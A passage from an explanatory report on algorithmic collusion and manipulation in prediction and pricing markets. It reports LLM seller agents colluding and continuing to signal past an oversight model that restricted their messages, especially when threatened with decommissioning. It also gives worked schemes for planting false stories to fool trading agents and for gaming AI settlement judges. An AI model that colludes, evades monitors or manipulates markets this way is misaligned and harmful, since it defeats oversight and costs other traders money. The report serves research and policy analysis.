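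| Basic version with both | $96.16 | $450 |

Sellers who could talk asked for higher prices, and their asking prices became more alike over time. Trade prices differed by $2.81, but this could be due to chance because the margins of error overlap. Groups that mixed the two models had a trade price between those of the two single-model groups, and those margins also overlap.

In the oversight test, another model read the sellers' messages. If it found strong signs of collusion, the software limited every later message to five characters. Some sellers kept signaling, for example with a down arrow. Oversight lowered the average price by about $4, but it had almost no effect when sellers also received a message from their chief executive threatening to decommission them if they didn't maintain healthy profit margins.

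These sellers earned much less than a cartel could have. If all five had sold a lot at $90 in every round, they would have earned $1,500 between them, more than twice what they earned in any version. When under pressure to earn, they made about $16 per lot, so their combined profit of $378 implies only about 23 sales out of a possible 150. Like GPT-5.4 in the experiment by Struski and colleagues, they often held out for a better price and missed the trade.

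The high prices are also weak evidence of collusion. With five sellers and five buyers, supply equals demand at any price between $80 and $100, so a price of $96 could reflect hard bargaining. Agrawal and colleagues instead treat $90, halfway between the sellers' cost and the buyers' value, as the competitive price. In the message to sellers, the chief executive also said that management was tracking the average price of their trades, which gave each seller a reason to charge more regardless of what the others did.

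### Why a high price is not enough

Economists think a cartel lasts because its members expect to be punished if they cheat. If nobody would punish a price cut, a firm that keeps its price high may be missing a chance to earn more. Calvano and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Q-learners with no memory, and so no way to punish anyone, still restricted their output, which raised prices. They restricted it more than programs with a memory did.

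Prices that move together don't prove that firms are punishing each other either. When a rival cuts its price, a firm that cares only about today's profit will usually cut its own to keep some customers. In the market that Calvano and colleagues used, such a firm would match 29 to 44 percent of the cut. Tran and Yu told an open model, gpt-oss-20b, that only the current period counted, which should remove any reason to punish. Its prices still followed its rival's earlier prices, the same pattern that Fish and colleagues had found.

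What the models write is also an unreliable guide to what they do. In Tran and Yu's experiments, open models setting prices mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16 percent of their responses, but none of the models retaliated.

### Forcing one agent to cheat

Tran and Yu therefore test for punishment directly. They copy a running market, including each agent's history and notes, and force one agent in the copy to cheat for one period. Then they let both markets continue and compare the rival's behavior in the two. Suppose both firms charge 1.81, and they make one firm in the copy charge 1.63. If the rival then charges 1.63 in the copy but still charges 1.81 in the original, the rival has matched the whole cut. They also measure whether the cheater made or lost money over the following periods.

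The two markets use the same random numbers, so nearly all the differences between them should come from the forced move. This worked well for models on the researchers' own computers, where two untouched copies gave the same answer 94 to 98 percent of the time. Copies run through OpenAI's service agreed only 23 to 45 percent of the time, so the results for GPT models are noisier.

The audit has three further checks:

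- **Placebos** are agents with no one to collude with or no reason to do so, such as a lone trader or a model told that only the current period matters. If they produce the same prices or orders as the agents under test, those prices or orders are not evidence of collusion.
- **Changes of scale** multiply all prices by ten or change the amount of noise trading. Competitors and cartels should both adjust in proportion, so an agent that doesn't adjust is probably following a fixed rule.
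- **Known punishers** are agents that the researchers instructed to retaliate, or Q-learners from the pricing experiment. The audit should detect them.

It detected most of them. One pair it missed had been told to punish whenever the total flow of orders looked too large. Random orders triggered this rule so often that the traders showed no clear reaction to real cheating. An audit could miss collusion for the same reason in a market full of gamblers.

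### Results for trading

In the standard Kyle market, as described earlier, Q-learners held back because of a learning bias and not because rivals punished cheating.

Language models trained by reinforcement learning also failed to punish cheating. Tran and Yu trained a small open model, Qwen3-0.6B, by having it trade against copies of itself. It learned to order v, the distance of the asset's value from its average. With twice the standard amount of noise, two competitors would each order 1.41v and two cartel members 1.06v. The model's orders were close to the cartel's, so they looked like collusion, and the traders earned about as much as a cartel. But neither trader reacted when the other cheated, and the model placed the same orders when it traded alone. It learned the same rule in a separate run with standard noise, where competitors would each order only 0.71v, so there the traders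 looked much more aggressive than competitors.

Models that traded from a prompt, without extra training, earned no more than competitors would, so they had no cartel profits to protect. In 24 tests where traders could see each other's orders, they never responded to cheating more than chance would explain. GPT-5.5, the newest model in the trading tests, ordered close to the competitive amount at both noise levels. Letting traders talk didn't lead to punishment either. Copies of Qwen3-8B proposed acting together in about 80 percent of their messages, but they never made threats or responded when a trader deviated.

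### Results for pricing

In the pricing game, Q-learners did punish cheaters, cutting their prices by 1.3 times as much as the cheater had. Qwen3-0.6B learned different behavior depending on the rival it trained against. The next table shows its behavior when Tran and Yu later paired it with a copy of itself. The product again costs 1 to make, and the last column is in units of one period's competitive profit.

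| Rival during training | Price | Profit, relative to competition | Share of a 10% cut that the other copy follows | Cheater's gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 1.50 | 1.05 times | None | −0.08 |
| One that copies the model's last price | 2.00 | 1.50 times | None | +0.39 |
| One that often cheats | 2.00 | 1.49 times | All | −0.18 |

In the first case, the model learned to add a fixed markup of 0.50. A price cut loses money there even without punishment, because the price is already close to the competitive level.

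The other two pairs look alike from outside, with the same price and almost the same profit. The model in the second row had learned that undercutting its training rival was unprofitable, but it had never trained against a rival that undercut first. It hadn't learned to respond, so a firm that undercut it would make money. The model in the third row had learned to match its rival's last price, which makes a 10 percent cut unprofitable for the rival.

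The third row describes the first of nine training runs that differed only in their random numbers. In seven runs, the two copies kept prices high, and in the other two they undercut each other into a price war. A 10 percent cut lost money in only four of the seven, and only narrowly in two of those four. With so few runs, the true share of training runs in which the copies enforce high prices could be anywhere from 14 to 79 percent. Even in the runs where they enforced high prices, cuts of up to 5 percent were profitable, partly because the copies were charging more than a monopolist would.

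Of nine prompted models in the pricing game, only GPT-5.2 punished a rival for cutting its price. It matched a 10 percent cut in full, while a firm maximizing its current profit would have matched only 37 percent of the cut. But it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not reliably above the competitive level. Most of the other models seemed to choose prices partly by the size of the numbers in the prompt. Multiplying the currency amounts by ten changed where prices fell relative to the competitive and monopoly levels in six of seven open-model setups.

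### How much punishment counts?

Even the Q-learners' punishment is open to dispute. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same pricing game and confirmed that a one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of the pairs. They then stopped the programs from learning and tested them further.

When they forced one program to raise its price instead of cutting it, the other still responded with a price cut in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, so the programs don't cut prices only in response to cheating. They also calculated the most profitable way to exploit each program, with no limit on the number of price changes, and found that it raised profits by an average of 17.5 percent. In five pairs trained until their behavior was stable, as in the original experiment, the gain was still 10.4 percent.

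Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because neither program tries the moves that would be profitable. Calvano and colleagues had argued against a purely mechanical explanation because, after a small forced price cut, both programs cut their prices further before raising them again. That looks like punishment, but a similar response to a price increase is hard to explain as a way to deter cheating.

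The disagreement is partly about definitions. Tran and Yu count any response that makes a forced deviation unprofitable as enforcement, whatever rule produces it. By that standard, the Q-learners enforce high prices, but only against a simple cheater. A more capable rival might find a profitable longer plan.

The same caution applies to the language-model results. Tran and Yu trained models of at most 4 billion parameters for about 100,000 periods in markets with one asset or two firms. GPT-5.2 was the only leading commercial model they audited in the pricing game, and stronger ones have since appeared. Their test could also miss an agent that tolerates one deviation but punishes repeated ones. The results show that cartel-like profits can arise without enforcement, but current models might still enforce a cartel.

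Newer reinforcement-learning methods sometimes learn quickly to punish cheating. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, programs using neural networks learned, within about 50,000 periods, punishments that made one-period cheating unprofitable in 36 percent of simulations.

### Agreements, habits and remedies

Competition law usually targets agreements between firms. *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing* (Wang and Ye, 2026) describes enforcement as traditionally depending on evidence of a "meeting of the minds" or other explicit communication. The legal test therefore differs from the economists' test. The messages between Agrawal's sellers might count as evidence of an agreement even if no seller would have punished another, while two agents that would punish each other for cheating might fall outside the law because they never communicate.

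Firms may still be responsible for what their software does. Fish and colleagues quote a US Justice Department official who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." But a firm may have trouble knowing what to check, since a few innocent-looking words in a prompt changed prices substantially. Asking the model may not help, since ChatGPT answered no when Fish and colleagues asked whether it would lead a seller into collusion.

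A regulator usually sees only the market outcome. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* cites a study of German petrol stations, where margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors all adopted pricing algorithms, but did not rise significantly when only one did. This suggests the algorithms affected one another, but it can't show whether any would have punished a price cut. To find out, an investigator would need a copy of the software and a realistic simulation of the market.

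The right remedy depends on the cause. If agents punish cheating, an exchange could make it harder for them to see who cheated, or change which agents meet. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that pairing frozen programs with unfamiliar partners removed 80 percent of the price increase. But the benefit may be temporary, because programs that keep learning can partly rebuild their coordination.

Hiding rivals' trades would not change the behavior of an agent that already ignores them. Its developer would have to change the training or the prompt, then check that the agent adjusts to markets of different sizes. If agents have merely learned not to undercut, like the model in the second row of the pricing table, a new competitor could profit by undercutting them, and competition might solve the problem without a regulator.

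Restricting information can also backfire. Wang and Ye simulated Q-learners that set prices while demand varied between high and low. Q-learners that gave heavy weight to future profits earned more when they were not told the level of demand, the opposite of what standard theory predicts. An exchange would therefore need to test similar restrictions on trading programs before adopting them.

### What this would do to event prices

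A cartel of informed traders makes the price respond too little to their information, while a learned habit can make it respond too little or too much. In the earlier example of an asset worth 80 cents with an average value of 50 cents, two competitors moved the price to about 70 cents and a cartel moved it to 65. If both traders followed the habit that Qwen3-0.6B learned, and the market maker kept its competitive pricing rule, the price would reach about 78 cents with standard noise and 64 cents with twice as much noise.

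The habit therefore makes the price more accurate in the first market and less accurate in the second. The habit may not last in the first market, where the traders would make only about a quarter of what competitors would earn. In the second, another informed trader could profit by pushing the price closer to 80, and nobody would retaliate.

If a trader in an enforced cartel stopped holding back from trading on what it knew, the others would punish it by trading harder on true information, which would make the price more accurate for a while. The cartel harms accuracy when the threat of punishment works and everyone holds back.

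The pricing experiments are more relevant to market makers, whose markup is the spread. Suppose competing market makers bid 49 cents for a contract and offer it at 51, while colluding ones bid 47 and offer it at 53. The midpoint is 50 cents either way, so someone who looks only at the midpoint would notice nothing wrong. But a trader with good reason to think the contract is worth 52 cents would buy at 51 and not at 53, so collusion would keep her information out of the price.

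## Can a trader push a price away from the truth and keep it there?

A manipulator sets out to distort a price and may accept a loss to do it, whereas colluding traders distort prices as a side effect of making money. For example, a candidate's supporters might want their candidate to look like a winner. Success depends mainly on whether other traders notice the error, have the money to correct it, and can earn enough by doing so. Prices in large election markets have usually recovered within hours or days, but in small markets part of a modest push can last for at least two months.

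### Why a manipulator might improve the price

The writer Matthew Yglesias argued that coal and oil companies would gladly lose money in a prediction market on climate change if a misleading price helped them defeat a clean-energy law. Hanson replied in *Rah Price Manipulators* that such companies would make the price more accurate, because other traders would expect to win money from them.

*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) adds to Kyle's model a manipulator who cares about profit but also wants the price close to a private target. If other traders know the average target, they allow for the push they expect, so it has no effect on prices. The part they can't predict works like a noise trader's orders. The manipulator loses money on it to informed traders, which makes research more profitable.

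In Kyle's model, a manipulator's unpredictable orders make order flow more informative only if the extra profit they create for informed traders brings in new information. Suppose the value and the noise both have a variance of 1. A lone informed trader expects a profit of 0.50, while each of two expects 0.236. If research costs 0.30, only one trader will do it, and order flow can remove half of the uncertainty about the value. If a manipulator's orders then double the variance of the noise, informed traders' profits rise by about 41 percent, so each of two would earn 0.333. A second trader does the research, and order flow can now remove two-thirds of the uncertainty. If research cost 0.40 instead, the second trader would stay out and order flow would be no more informative than before.

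Hanson distinguishes this average effect from the effect of a single trade. Suppose a contract trades at 50 cents and someone places a large buy order. The buyer is equally likely to be an insider, whose information would justify 80 cents, or a manipulator who knows nothing. The price should rise to 65 cents, the average of 50 and 80. If the buyer is the manipulator, the price is then 15 cents too high, even though the other traders responded correctly to what they knew.

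Hanson and Oprea's model also assumes that traders don't mind risk, pay no trading costs and never run out of money. It includes only one manipulator, and everyone knows how strongly that manipulator wants to move the price. Hanson describes the result as a reasonable presumption, not a guarantee.

### What a push costs

Suppose an LMSR market with b = 100 has a correct price of 0.50. Pushing it to 0.60 means buying about 40.5 shares for $22.30. They are worth $20.30 on average, so the manipulator expects to lose about $2, and whoever moves the price back expects to gain the same amount. If others correct the price every day for a month, a manipulator who pushes it up 30 times expects to lose about $61 in total and ties up about $670.

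The expected loss grows faster than the size of the push. Moving the price to 0.80 carries an expected loss of about $22, 11 times as much as moving it to 0.60. The loss is also proportional to b, so with b = 10,000 the push to 0.60 would lose about $204 on average.

These costs arise only if someone corrects the price. If nobody does, the manipulator can sell the shares back just before settlement for what they cost, and so distort the price without losing money.

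### Laboratory markets

Early experiments supported Hanson's view. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) describes one from 2006, in which Hanson, Oprea and Porter gave some traders a bonus that rose with the median trading price. The other traders knew these traders wanted a higher price and allowed for it, so the manipulation failed.

In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues added outside observers who had to forecast an asset's value from its price. Some traders earned more when more observers predicted a particular value. These traders tried to move prices, but this did not make the observers' forecasts less accurate.

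Deck and colleagues then tested a manipulator with large advantages. In each three-minute market, eight traders received a private signal about whether an asset was worth 0 or 100, and each signal had a two-thirds chance of being right. Forecasters watched the trading and divided a budget between the two outcomes. In 16 of 20 markets, a manipulator who knew the asset's value also traded, holding a third of all the cash. The manipulator's pay depended only on how much money the forecasters put on the wrong outcome, so trading losses didn't reduce it.

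Without manipulators, the average price had a correlation of 0.69 with the value implied by all eight signals. When the ordinary traders had as much cash in total as the manipulated market, the correlation was 0.59. In the session with manipulators it was 0.02, so forecasters could learn essentially nothing from the price. Inexperienced forecasters did worse than they would have by guessing, because they tended to put more money on the wrong outcome.

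The manipulators mostly made prices less informative rather than convincingly false. Average prices stayed closer to 50, whatever the truth was. The manipulators took part in 57 percent of trades but posted only 22 percent of the offers, so the balance between waiting offers to buy and to sell still contained some information. The best forecasters followed that balance and ignored the price. A manipulator who knew this could also post misleading offers.

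Several differences could explain why manipulation worked in Deck and colleagues' experiment but not in the earlier ones. The earlier manipulators lost their own money, and because several of them shared the same goal, each could leave the expensive trading to the others. In the 2006 experiment, everyone also knew which way the manipulators would push the price. Deck and colleagues used one rich manipulator at a time, who had nothing to lose and whose direction was not predictable.

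The new experiment also left out the response that Hanson's argument relies on, because the eight traders couldn't buy better information and nobody else could join the market to take the manipulator's money. The result is therefore most relevant to questions that only a few people can know anything about, such as whether a company will launch a product on time. Deck and colleagues ran only one session of each kind, with four people taking turns as the manipulator, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

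Manipulation can also do harm by making people distrust accurate prices. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021), eight traders bet on which of three situations was true. Four managers then watched the prices and voted on a policy. The right policy paid each manager 400 units, a wrong one cost 400, and keeping the status quo paid 100.

Without manipulators, the highest-priced contract was the correct one in more than 90 percent of markets. When two of the eight traders stood to gain from a wrong policy, this fell to 75 percent if everyone knew about them, and to 68 percent if everyone knew only that there was a 50 percent chance they were present. Even at 68 percent, a group of managers who always followed the price would have earned 144 units on average, more than the status quo paid. But the managers often ignored the price or voted against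 it, and earned less than 100. When they suspected manipulation but there was none, they still gave up 37 percent of what the policy could have earned them.

### Attacks on election markets

On October 15, 2004, someone sold so many contracts on George W. Bush's re-election that the price on the TradeSports exchange fell from 54 to 10 in a few minutes. Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, found that the effect was statistically undetectable three minutes after the selling stopped. A smaller attack the previous month had lowered the price by 13 points, and its effect took about 45 minutes to fade.

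Rhode and Strumpf found the same pattern elsewhere. Party operatives openly bet on their own candidates in New York's election markets between 1880 and 1944, and prices returned to near their earlier level within days. In 2000, Rhode and Strumpf made random bets on the Iowa Electronic Markets totaling about 2 percent of trading, and prices typically recovered in a few hours.

The October attack may still have succeeded. It required about $20,000 and received wide press coverage, while a full-page advertisement in the Wall Street Journal would have cost $200,000. We don't know whether the seller wanted publicity, but if so, the price's recovery wouldn't have mattered.

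### Small pushes in 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested markets on Manifold that were much smaller and less closely watched than those on presidential elections. Traders there used play money that they could convert into donations to charity. Between December 2023 and April 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They bought Yes in the first group until the price rose by 5 points, bought No in the second until it fell by 5 points, and did nothing in the third.

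The trades therefore moved average prices in the Yes and No groups 10 points further apart. The gap was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. Prices recovered faster in some kinds of market than in others.

| Markets | Gap after one week | Share of the push undone |
|---|---|---|
| All 817 | 7.5 points | 25% |
| Some trading in the previous day | 4.9 points | 51% |
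| No trading in the previous day | 8.1 points | 19% |
| Same question on Metaculus | 5.3 points | 47% |
| Question not on Metaculus | 7.7 points | 23% |
| More traders than the median | 6.7 points | 33% |
| Fewer traders than the median | 8.3 points | 17% |

Only the difference by recent trading is statistically significant, though the other two come close. All three make sense. A trader who can look up a separate forecast on Metaculus has less reason to trust the price, and a market with more traders has more money available to correct a wrong price.

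Traders also had little to gain from correcting these errors. Rasooly and Rozzi skipped any market where the push would have cost more than $2 worth of play money. In a market near 50 percent, undoing a $2 push would earn a trader about 10 cents on average.

Manifold briefly offered markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars, and Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 of them, pushing prices by 4 points. The average trade cost $15.72. Prices seemed to recover faster than in the main experiment, but they were still higher in the Yes group than in the No group on all six days after the trades that had complete data. Using real money therefore doesn't stop a push from affecting prices for days, at least when the amounts are small.

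This evidence conflicts less with the election cases than it seems. A 44-point fall in a few minutes is obviously strange, but a 5-point rise could easily be a reaction to news. The Iowa experiment also included only 15 bets in two related markets, so it could have missed a small lasting effect.

Moving a well-calibrated price by 5 percentage points does little damage for most forecasting purposes, since it worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0025. But the same move could matter a great deal to someone who acts when the price crosses a threshold.

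### A trader with much of the money

Moving the price in a large market takes far more capital than moving it in a small one. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a French trader whose $45 million bet on Donald Trump temporarily raised Trump's odds on Polymarket in 2024. Trump won, so a huge one-sided bet alone isn't evidence of manipulation. The paper also simulates a market with 100 well-informed traders and one large trader whose belief is wrong and never changes.

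They also derived a simple rule for the size of the error. Let v be the true probability, w the probability the large trader acts on, p the price, and s the large trader's share of all the money. Each trader's order is roughly proportional to money multiplied by the gap between belief and price. The price stops moving when the orders cancel out:

(1 − s)(v − p) + s(w − p) = 0

Rearranging this gives

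p − v = s(w − v)

The error in the price is therefore the large trader's share of the money times the error in their belief. In the simulations, a trader whose belief was 10 points too high needed about 40 percent of the money to cause a meaningful error, which by this rule would be 4 points. A manipulator can deliberately trade as if the event were certain, but with a tenth of the money and a true chance of 50 percent, this would move the price by only about 5 points.

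The push goes further if other traders copy the price. Suppose each of them puts a weight h on the price and 1 − h on the truth. The same reasoning then gives

p − v = s(w − v) / (s + (1 − s)(1 − h))

If the large trader has 30 percent of the money and trades as if the probability is 75 percent when it is really 50, the price settles at 57.5 cents when the other traders don't copy it. It settles at about 61.5 cents if h, the weight they give the price, is 0.5, and at about 66 cents if h is 0.75. If they rely entirely on the price, it reaches 75 cents.

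These figures describe where the price would settle if the large trader kept the same share of the money. In the full simulations, moderate copying barely changed how quickly prices recovered, while complete copying slowed recovery and made prices swing back and forth. Stubborn traders, who update their beliefs slowly, also prolonged errors. The large trader's mistakes gave well-informed traders a chance to profit, as Hanson argued they would, but the price was still wrong in the meantime.

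### Does a false price reach the news?

A manipulator who wants publicity needs journalists to quote the price before it recovers. In *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) compared 173.7 million trades with 6,990 news articles from 2024 and 2025. They found 44,976 price jumps of at least 5 points during bursts of mostly one-sided buying or selling. Journalists cited a market's odds about 33 percent more often after a jump than in that market's ordinary weeks.

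This doesn't show that the jumps caused the coverage, since a real event can move the price and interest reporters at the same time. Ibrahim and Zaki don't claim that anyone manipulated these markets. A market's earlier trading volume predicted citations much better than the size of the jump did.

Cheap price pushes therefore rarely make the news. In the least prominent fifth of markets, a 5-point move typically came with about $5,200 of net buying or selling, and the press cited 0.55 percent of jumps within a week. In the most prominent fifth, a move of that size came with about $57,000, and the press cited 6.93 percent of jumps. Dividing the dollar amount by the share of jumps cited gives roughly $700,000 to $1 million of trading per cited jump, however prominent the market.

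A national campaign or a large company could afford that, and the real cost could be much lower because the manipulator can resell the contracts and lose only part of the money. A manipulator could also tip off a reporter instead of waiting for one to notice. But a deliberate push might attract traders who quickly reverse it. The estimate comes from ordinary trading, so it doesn't measure how well planned manipulation would work.

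### What AI agents might correct

The most hopeful possibility is that AI agents, which can trade for very small rewards, will correct errors too small to interest people, such as the $2 push in the LMSR example. They can also watch thousands of quiet markets, the kind of market where pushes lasted longest on Manifold.

The existing evidence offers only limited support. Bots did a large part of the trading on Manifold during Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment, yet many of the errors survived. Those bots were looking for inefficiencies, but today's language models are much better at judging whether a price makes sense. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with current models.

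To correct a false price, an agent also needs a forecast that doesn't depend on that price. Some models can produce one, as the test with hidden Kalshi prices showed. But agents might not correct a false price if their forecasts follow the odds as closely as the forecasts in the World Cup test did.

In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, the more weight traders put on the price, the more of a push persisted. When they relied on the price completely, traders reversed none of the push. Giving the price some weight is often sensible because it may reflect information that an agent lacks, but this becomes dangerous if the agent forgets that its belief came partly from the price.

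Suppose an agent estimates a 50 percent chance, sees a price of 60 cents, and gives the two equal weight. It sells until the price reaches 55. If it keeps its original estimate and repeats the calculation, it will next aim for 52.5 and eventually bring the price back to 50. If it replaces its estimate with 55, it will stop there, and half of the 10-cent push will remain. News coverage could have a similar effect if an agent finds an article that quotes the false price and treats it as independent support. Both scenarios are conjecture, since none of these experiments tested a language-model market with a false price and a known manipulator.

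AI could also make manipulation cheaper. Rasooly and Rozzi pushed prices in about 545 markets for a total of at most about $1,100 in play money. They think a manipulator could do better by trading repeatedly in different sizes, which would look less suspicious. Software could easily do this, although the manipulator would still lose money whenever other traders corrected the price.

### Planted information

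A manipulator may not need to trade if other traders believe what they read. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that well-chosen comments on a market could move its price, but they didn't test this. Ross, So and colleagues' simulation with false comments is the closest test with language models. Those comments included trading instructions, so the simulation doesn't show how often a merely misleading article would fool an agent that could check other sources.

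Planting false information could also turn the manipulator's expected loss into a profit. In the earlier LMSR market, where the correct price is 0.50 and b = 100, the manipulator first buys 40.5 shares for $22.30, which raises the price to 0.60. She then publishes a false story that convinces a group of agents that the event has a 70 percent chance of happening, and they buy until the price is 0.70. She sells her shares for about $26.60, for a profit of about $4.30. Her sales lower the price to about 0.61, but the agents still believe the story, so they buy again and return it to 0.70.

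If the agents all run the same model, one convincing false story might fool them all. A trader who knew the story was false could then sell a contract worth 50 cents for 70. Hanson's argument depends on this reward for correcting errors, but here the owners of the fooled agents would pay it, and the manipulator would already have taken her profit.

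## What if a trader can change the outcome or the settlement?

A manipulator who pushes a price away from the truth normally loses money at settlement, because the contract pays according to what happened. She can avoid that loss if she can change what happens, or what the exchange declares to have happened. In the earlier LMSR example, pushing a contract from 50 to 60 cents cost a manipulator about $2 on average. If she makes sure the event happens, she gains $18.20 instead. Anyone who sells to her because the price looks too high loses money. A busier market makes the problem worse, since she can buy more contracts before the price rises.

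### Ten seconds of bitcoin trading

The best evidence comes from contracts that settle on the price of bitcoin. Since February 12, 2026, Polymarket has run a new contract every five minutes that pays $1 if bitcoin ends the period at or above its starting price. In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) studied about 16,000 of these contracts from the first two months. Polymarket took the starting and ending prices from Chainlink, a service that combines data from many exchanges. They measured bitcoin trading on Binance, whose price stays very close to Chainlink's.

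Someone who holds Up contracts can buy bitcoin just before the close to lift its price above the level at which they pay out. Bitcoin moved by less than 0.07 percent in half of the periods, so a small push can be enough. Suppose a trader buys 5,000 Up contracts at 5 cents each, for $250, and pushing the price gives them a one-in-three chance of paying out. Their expected payout is then about $1,670, so she can expect to profit if buying and reselling the bitcoin costs her less than about $1,420.

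Before any of these short contracts existed, trading on Binance in the last ten seconds of a five-minute period looked much like trading in the rest of it. Once the five-minute contract was live, one-sided buying or selling in those seconds was about 50 percent higher, relative to the rest of the period. The jump was 3.9 times as large when the contract was trading between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the close, which is when a push is most likely to decide the outcome. A move caused by real news should have lasted, but Bitcoin's price partly reversed. Within ten seconds after the close, it lost about a quarter of the final move when the contract had been undecided and about a tenth otherwise.

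Dai and colleagues labeled a period "manipulated" if its final burst of trading, relative to typical trading earlier in the period, was among the largest tenth. Favorites priced at 90 cents or more lost 34 percent of the time when such a burst ran against them, compared with 1 percent in ordinary periods.

That difference doesn't prove intent. A large last-second order can reverse a result whatever its purpose, and about half of the bursts favored each side, as unrelated orders would. But the contract was undecided in 18.7 percent of the manipulated periods and only 4.4 percent of the others, even though the researchers' measure used no information from Polymarket. Traders with no interest in the contract would have no reason to concentrate their orders in undecided periods.

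The researchers then looked for wallets that had traded in at least five manipulated periods and made at least $2,000 in them. They found 821 such wallets among about 243,000. These wallets roughly broke even in other periods but gained $8.2 million in the manipulated ones. In those manipulated periods, ordinary traders lost $7.6 million and market makers $0.6 million.

These profit figures are less reliable than the evidence from bitcoin's price. The researchers chose the wallets by their profits, and acknowledge that some could have qualified by luck. Lucky traders would also tend to break even in the other periods. A better check would be to choose wallets by their profits in half of the manipulated periods and measure their profits in the other half. The records also don't show which wallets belonged to AI agents. The precise timing suggests software, but it could be a simple fixed-rule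 program.

The pushes can also harm people who never trade the contract. In the researchers' model, a late bitcoin order is less likely to come from someone with information, so market makers can safely offer to trade more bitcoin. But the closing price also becomes less informative about bitcoin's value. In the last ten seconds of undecided contracts, the amount on offer near the current price rose by about 19 percent on Binance relative to other contracts. It fell by 64 percent on Polymarket, where market makers risked selling to a manipulator.

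### Could it be hedging?

A market maker that has sold Up contracts loses money if bitcoin rises, and can protect itself by buying bitcoin. Dai and colleagues give two reasons why such hedging can't explain the bursts. First, when one side is almost certain to win, a small change in bitcoin's price barely affects the contract's value, so there is almost nothing to hedge. Yet a third of the bursts against these favorites ended in an upset. Second, market makers built up their positions throughout the five minutes, but cumulative bitcoin buying on Binance was close to zero after 215 seconds, and about $1.7 million of buying came in the last ten seconds.

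The first reason is stronger, because a tiny move in bitcoin can change the payout of an undecided contract from nothing to a dollar, so a market maker might sensibly do much of its hedging at the end. Hedging could explain part of the bursts in undecided contracts, but not why someone would start pushing against a near-certain favorite.

### Settling on an average

One remedy is a longer contract. In the researchers' model, a push can decide the outcome only if earlier buying and selling have nearly balanced. If one order in five comes from an informed trader, their formula gives a 48 percent chance of this after two orders, 20 percent after ten and 8 percent after thirty. Data from Polymarket's 15-minute contract fit the prediction. The contract settled by the same rule, but bitcoin order flow rose by only about 7 percent in its last ten seconds, with no detectable reversal afterward.

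Another remedy is to settle on an average price. The first version of the paper appeared on June 30, 2026, and Polymarket announced a month later that it would change its settlement rule. Since August 14, the five-minute contract has settled on bitcoin's average price over 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds has a sixth of its former effect. The next table compares how often favorites lost under the two rules.

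| Favorite's price | Single price, burst against favorite | Single price, ordinary periods | 60-second average, burst against favorite | 60-second average, ordinary periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 cents | 65.4% | 41.4% | 23.5% | 46.3% |
| 60–70 cents | 68.3% | 29.1% | 16.0% | 32.9% |
| 70–80 cents | 54.3% | 17.7% | 22.5% | 24.4% |
| 80–90 cents | 54.4% | 8.7% | 12.0% | 13.2% |
| 90 cents or more | 34.2% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 2.0% |

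(The researchers took the favorite's price ten seconds before the close under the old rule and 60 seconds before under the new one.)

Bursts stopped producing extra upsets, as the arithmetic would suggest, but the change in the bitcoin orders themselves is more revealing. In the 79 days before the switch, the last-second jump was still 3.3 times as large in undecided contracts as in others. In a period of the same length afterward, there was no detectable difference. This strongly suggests that the contract had been causing the trades. The comparison can't completely separate manipulation from hedging, because averaging also reduces the need to hedge in the final seconds.

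The researchers found little sign that manipulators had spread their pushes over the full minute. The 921 apparent manipulators they identified from the period before the switch saw their profits in manipulated periods fall from $7.4 million to $8,000. Some of that fall would have happened anyway if part of their earlier success was luck.

### When people decide what happened

An exchange can settle a contract on an average price, but if the contract is about whether a president signed an agreement, someone has to decide the answer, and traders can try to influence that person.

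On many Polymarket contracts, a proposer puts up a deposit and states the outcome, which stands unless someone challenges it. If the dispute continues, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote, with one vote per token. Those who vote with the majority earn a reward, and those who don't can lose some of their tokens. Each voter therefore has a reason to vote the way they expect others to. This encourages honesty if everyone expects an honest result, but it also encourages people to follow a large holder whose vote they can guess and who may have bet on the contract.

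In March 2025, UMA voters ruled that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with Donald Trump, although the two governments had not yet concluded one. Traders had staked about $7 million on the question on Polymarket, and one large holder reportedly cast around a quarter of the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the ruling was unexpected but refused refunds.

Disputes can arise without dishonesty. Later that year, traders argued over whether the jacket and trousers that Volodymyr Zelensky wore to a NATO summit counted as a suit. Several news outlets had called it a suit, but the voters decided it wasn't. In such a case, the price partly reflects how traders expect the voters to read the rules, which is not what most people looking at the price want to know.

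Language models could settle disputes more cheaply, and they would have no bets of their own. But if traders knew which model would judge a contract, they could ask it beforehand how it would rule and bet on that instead of the event. They could also test what kind of article would change its answer and then publish one. The earlier finding that three AI judges often made the same mistakes suggests that a panel of models would give only limited protection.

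Traders can also pressure the source that the judges rely on. In March 2026, Emanuel Fabian, a reporter at The Times of Israel, said he had received death threats from people who had bet on Polymarket about Iranian strikes. Fabian had reported that a missile hit open ground near Beit Shemesh. The bettors wanted him to say that Israel had intercepted it, because an intercepted missile would not count as a strike. Requiring several independent sources would make threats against any one reporter less useful, although some events have only one witness or one official record.

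### Insiders who know, and insiders who act

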